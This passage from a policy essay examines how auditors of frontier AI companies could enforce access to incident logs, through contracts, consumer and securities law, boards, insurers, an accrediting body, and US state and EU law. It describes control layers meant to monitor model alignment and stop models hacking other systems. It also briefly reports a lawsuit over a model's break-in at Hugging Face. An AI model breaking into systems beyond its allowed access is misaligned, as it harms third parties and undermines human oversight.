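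Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so readers got no independent opinion on some of the subjects that worried the regulator most. In other cases, auditors judged the company partly by its own interpretation of vague legal terms. A right to data can't solve that problem, because if the law requires "reasonable" measures and nobody has defined them, even an auditor with perfect access has to decide what standard to apply.

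The reports also came slowly. The first group of companies had to comply from August 2023, but the public couldn't read about those early months until more than a year later. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period, which is a good reason for AI auditors to report more often.

A company that breaks the Act, including its audit rules, can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The case didn't test how the Commission would treat a company that obstructed its auditors.

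Illinois has adopted a similar arrangement for AI. According to Charnock and colleagues, its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

The table compares the main terms of the four models.

| Model | Access | Authority | Who pays | Publication | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | All the bank's affairs; officers and agents must answer under oath | Public officials who report to a regulator | Banks, through compulsory charges | Normally confidential; the Comptroller may publish if the bank ignores recommendations | Prison for corrupt obstruction; the bank can lose its charter if an affiliate refuses |
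| US nuclear resident inspectors | Records, premises and activities, with the same access as plant employees | Public officials who report to a regulator | Mostly plants and other licence holders, through compulsory fees | Most reports, except on security | Daily fines or loss of the licence |
| Contract audits under DORA | Premises, systems and documents relevant to the service | A contract whose terms the law prescribes | Usually the bank | None required | Court action and loss of the contract; daily penalties for suppliers designated as critical |
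| Digital Services Act audits | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions | A private firm that the company chooses, with rights in law | The audited company | Public version within three months; regulators get the full one | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

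## What could make a voluntary promise binding?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, and nine more had signed by July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* includes a promise of safety testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts".

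### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

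The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten, some of which hardly develop models.

The commitment closest to an auditor's right was to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards. Companies scored an average of 34.4% on it, and half scored zero. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but they would probably have wanted to advertise that anyway.

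A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may have done the work without publishing any evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero but had a good reason not to publish details. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard the commitments were to check than of how honest the companies were.

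Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to how the White House designed the commitments. The wording was often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did. They recommend precise commitments that outsiders can verify, perhaps with a public progress report after six months. A promise that auditors may read the full incident log within a week of asking would be easier to check than a promise of "appropriate information", because people could disagree about what counts as appropriate.

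A company can withdraw even a precise promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. Outsiders could criticise the decision, but they had no obvious legal way to reverse it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

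1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

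Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for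 the auditors to finish their work.

The published terms leave open nearly every question about auditors' rights, including what auditors may see, who chooses them, whether they may publish, and what happens if a company refuses a request. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it ordinary API access, forbid it to publish, and still meet the deadline. It is also unclear whether "hire" covers METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic, though this may matter little for Anthropic because it also has Accenture.

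The board committee is the most useful part for auditors because it gives them someone to report to other than the managers whose work they check. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

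The December deadline also gives auditors some bargaining power, because six companies need an auditor by then and auditors are scarce. An experienced evaluator could ask for access and publication rights before signing. This would work less well if companies turned to large consulting firms that asked for less.

The government may still fill some of the gaps. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days run from the charter's adoption, they end on 12 February, about two weeks after the companies' own standards are due. The task force has also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers that covers "model control and accountability".

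### A contract with the auditor

Suppose a company's charter says that every auditor it engages may read its complete incident log. An auditor asks for the log in the third week of a six-month assignment, and the company refuses without giving a reason.

The charter alone probably wouldn't give the auditor grounds to sue. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and a company that publishes a policy hasn't made a bargain with anyone in particular. The auditor might argue that it turned down other work because of the promise, but it would have to convince a judge that relying on the promise was reasonable, and even then it might recover only its costs.

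A company can solve this problem by including the current charter in its contract with each auditor. If the company later rewrites the charter, the auditor keeps the rights it signed up for.

Money would still be a poor remedy. If the refusal wastes two months' work by six people who each cost $25,000 a month, the auditor loses $300,000, and paying that would hardly affect a frontier AI company. The contract could set a larger sum in advance, but courts generally won't enforce one that is far out of proportion to the likely loss.

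The auditor needs an order that the company hand over the log. A court can issue one if money is not an adequate substitute, but the case could easily outlast a six-month assignment. Arbitration can be much faster. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, for example, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. Arbitration is usually private, so the contract should let the auditor publish the ruling.

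A contract gives the auditor a legal right to demand the log. But an auditor that hopes to return next year may not want to take the company to arbitration. So the contract could also let someone else bring the claim, such as a body that accredits auditors.

### Deceptive statements to customers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC has used this power to enforce many promises that companies don't have to publish, such as the details of their privacy policies.

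In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of several deceptions, including labeling apps "verified" without checking their security any more than it checked other apps'. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its conduct. It paid no fine, which is typical because the FTC can usually fine a company only for breaking an existing order or rule. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order's privacy terms, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

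Refusing to give the auditor the log wouldn't by itself make the charter deceptive, since the company may have meant the promise when it wrote it. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company kept advertising full access after deciding to withhold the log. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about the promise. A hospital that chose the model because of the audit would be a much better witness to that than a student with a free account.

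The FTC may be reluctant to act at all. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The omission may mean little, since Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the AI task force.

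State attorneys general enforce similar laws and don't need the FTC's permission. In California they can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the total could be large if a court counts each customer who saw the statement as a separate violation. Californian law has also been applied to companies' claims about their own ethics. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Voters have since limited private lawsuits of this kind to people who lost money or property.

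The most likely result of any of these cases is that the company stops making the claim. It might delete the incident log from its charter, and the auditor still wouldn't be able to read the log.

### Statements to investors

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, which would give investors a reason to care whether it keeps its promises. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the offering document without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic would be taking a serious risk if it said there that auditors could read its incident log when it had already refused one of them.

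If the refusal came after the offering, the document would have been true when Anthropic wrote it. Investors would then have to prove that the company later made a false statement, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the deception cost them money. Suppose the log recorded a serious incident and the shares fell by 1% when the news came out. At a valuation of $2 trillion, investors would lose $20 billion, so plenty of lawyers would take the case.

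The wording of the promise matters a great deal. Hewlett-Packard's investors argued that its ethics code was a false statement because the chief executive had broken it. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because the code expressed aspirations and didn't guarantee that everyone would follow it. A court would probably also treat "We believe in working openly with auditors" as an aspiration, whereas "Auditors have read every entry in our incident log" is a statement of fact.

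Regulators can use this route too. In January 2019 a dam owned by Vale, a Brazilian mining company with shares listed in New York, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and of assuring investors that 100% of its dams were certified stable. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. The SEC had no power to regulate dams, but it could punish a company for misleading investors about their safety.

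OpenAI has postponed its own public offering, but the general ban on fraud in selling securities also covers private sales. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors in a funding round that large could also ask for an auditor's findings before they pay, which would be quicker than suing afterwards.

### The board

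The independent committee required by the Accord could act faster than a court. If the auditor complained on Monday, the directors could order managers to produce the log by Tuesday. OpenAI already has a safety committee with the power to delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board.

Directors have a legal reason to take an auditor's complaint seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith ignore a danger central to the business. Boeing's shareholders brought such a claim against its directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a judge let the claim proceed, partly because no board committee had been directly responsible for airplane safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

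If managers refused to give an auditor the incident log, a letter from the auditor saying so would count against the directors in a shareholder lawsuit. But the legal standard is high, and shareholders would be unlikely to win unless the directors had ignored repeated warnings and serious harm had followed. The risk of a lawsuit gives directors a reason to help the auditor, but it doesn't legally require them to.

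Some boards are also weaker than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who overruled him on an audit could lose their seats. Auditors may still find it worthwhile to complain to an independent committee of such a board, because its members have their own reputations to protect.

### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer could make an auditor's access a condition of cover. If the company refused to give the auditor the log, the insurer might raise the premium, decline to renew the policy or, depending on its terms, refuse to pay a claim. Insurers already treat false statements about security this way. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber insurance, alleging that the firm had claimed to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but used it only on its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation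 within weeks.

This works only if the company wants the insurance. A very large company could cover most losses itself, and some insurers would rather exclude AI from their policies than investigate it.

Government buyers could put the charter's promises into their purchasing contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe the US government three times what the government lost, and courts have applied this to suppliers that hid breaches of important contract terms. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies, and the former employee received $2.61 million of that.

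An auditor could in theory bring the same kind of claim, but would probably never work inside an AI company again. More realistically, the buyer would ask for the auditor's limits statement each year and withhold payment if the company has refused something it promised. The current administration prefers companies to police themselves, so state and European buyers may be more willing to try this.

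### A body that accredits auditors and hears complaints

Courts, insurers and government buyers know little about incident logs. A specialist body could accredit auditors, much as the PCAOB registers accounting firms, and settle disputes between auditors and AI companies.

In the example, the auditor would complain to this body, which would give the company a few days to justify its refusal. If the company replied that the log contained trade secrets, a reviewer bound by confidentiality could read it on the company's premises and decide whether that was true. The body would then publish its ruling without revealing the secrets. This would also help an honest company, because the ruling would confirm that it had a good reason to refuse.

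The body would need a penalty that doesn't depend on legislation. It could own a certification mark, a kind of trademark that shows a product or service meets a standard, and license it to companies that keep the charter. If a company ignored a ruling, the body could withdraw the licence, and the company could face a trademark lawsuit if it kept displaying the mark. An agreement among auditors to boycott the company would be riskier, because competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone may break antitrust law.

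California's two September laws on evaluators are the beginnings of such a system, but they deal with who may audit. Someone would still have to hear auditors' complaints about companies.

Whoever runs the body must also be independent. Companies would doubt the rulings of the AI Evaluator Forum because it consists of evaluators, and auditors would doubt those of the companies' own Frontier Model Forum. A body that depends on fees from AI companies could also become lax in its rulings unless someone checked its work. For example, TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to re-check each site every year. In 2014 the FTC found that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

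### What existing AI law adds

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Mintz (2026) describes both laws as disclosure-only, and neither gives auditors a right of access.

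SB 53 could still help, because it penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company wrote its charter into the framework, refusing auditors the incident log would violate state law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

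This is probably the easiest way for a company to make its charter legally binding in advance, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and $1 million is a small sum for a frontier AI company. The company may also change its framework, though it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anyone who compared the two versions would at least see if the company had removed the right to the incident log.

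Illinois goes further with SB 315, which, as ML Strategies notes, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. The audits start in 2028. A company would struggle to comply if it withheld so much that no auditor could finish. But the duty to have an audit falls on the company, and it is less clear whether an auditor could use the law to demand a particular record. If the company refused to hand over the log, the auditor might have to write that it could not confirm compliance and leave any further action to the state.

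Congress could also override these state laws. Duball notes that it has tried before to pre-empt state rules on AI.

In the European Union, the Code of Practice gives auditors no clear right to an incident log. The AI Act behind the Code gives stronger powers, but to the European Commission. The Commission can require documents from developers of general-purpose models. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand the access they need, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

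The auditor in the example could tell the Commission that the log exists, if its contract allows. The Commission could then demand the log, but would not have to show it to the auditor. The Commission can make the same kind of demand of companies that never signed the Code, such as Meta.

The table compares how the refusal might end under each route. The times are rough guesses.

| Route | Who can act | Might the auditor read the log? | Time |
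|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The auditor | Yes, if an arbitrator or court orders it | Weeks in arbitration, a year or more in court |
| Consumer protection | The FTC or a state attorney general | Unlikely | Years |
| Securities law | Investors or the SEC | Unlikely, though the investors' lawyers might | Years |
| Board committee | Independent directors | Yes, if they overrule the managers | Days |
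| Insurance or government purchasing | The insurer or buyer | Only if the insurer or buyer insists | Until the next renewal or payment |
| Complaints body | The body, after the auditor complains | Yes, if the company accepts the ruling | Weeks |
| SB 53, with the charter in the framework | California's attorney general | Unlikely | Months or years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Unlikely, though the Commission might | Months |

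Other people's lawsuits may also force a company to disclose a log. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. If that case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask the court to make OpenAI produce relevant records, which an auditor without a contract can't do.

### Can an auditor have authority if the company can dismiss it?

Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had, and companies could do the same under most of these arrangements. The usual reply is that the auditor can publish the refusal, and that customers, investors and regulators will assume the worst.

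In theory this reply is very strong. Suppose everyone knows that each company has an incident log it could show the auditor. A company with a clean log will show it. Readers will then suspect any company that refuses, so a company with only a few minor incidents will show its log too, to avoid being mistaken for one with a worse record. If readers keep reasoning this way, only the company with the worst log gains nothing by showing it.

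In practice, people often don't assume the worst when information is withheld. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), studied 1,303 films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10–30% more in American cinemas than comparable films. Many cinema-goers apparently didn't infer that the withheld films were likely to be bad. Insurers and large customers would probably think harder about a missing incident log, but most chatbot users will never hear that it is missing.

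The best evidence from AI so far is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR could not make Anthropic publish the redacted evidence, but it disclosed the redactions, which showed people with more power, including the UK parliamentary committee, where to look. Anthropic still refused the committee's first request, so it was willing to accept the consequences of refusing.

An auditor whom the company can dismiss has influence but no authority, and that influence is weakest when the evidence would hurt the company most. Suppose the company would lose $100 million in business if the public learned that it had refused to show the auditor a log. It would show the auditor a log whose disclosure would cost it $20 million, but hide one that would cost it $5 billion. A fine has the same weakness if it is smaller than the loss the company expects to avoid, as a $1 million fine under SB 53 often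 would be.

A company could partly solve this problem by giving up control of the log before it knows what the log will contain. Each day it would send an encrypted copy of new entries to an independent custodian, who would have to open them to any auditor under contract. Managers could still stop sending entries or leave an incident out. But the custodian would notice a missing day at once and could tell the auditor and the board before the company had worked out how bad any incident was.
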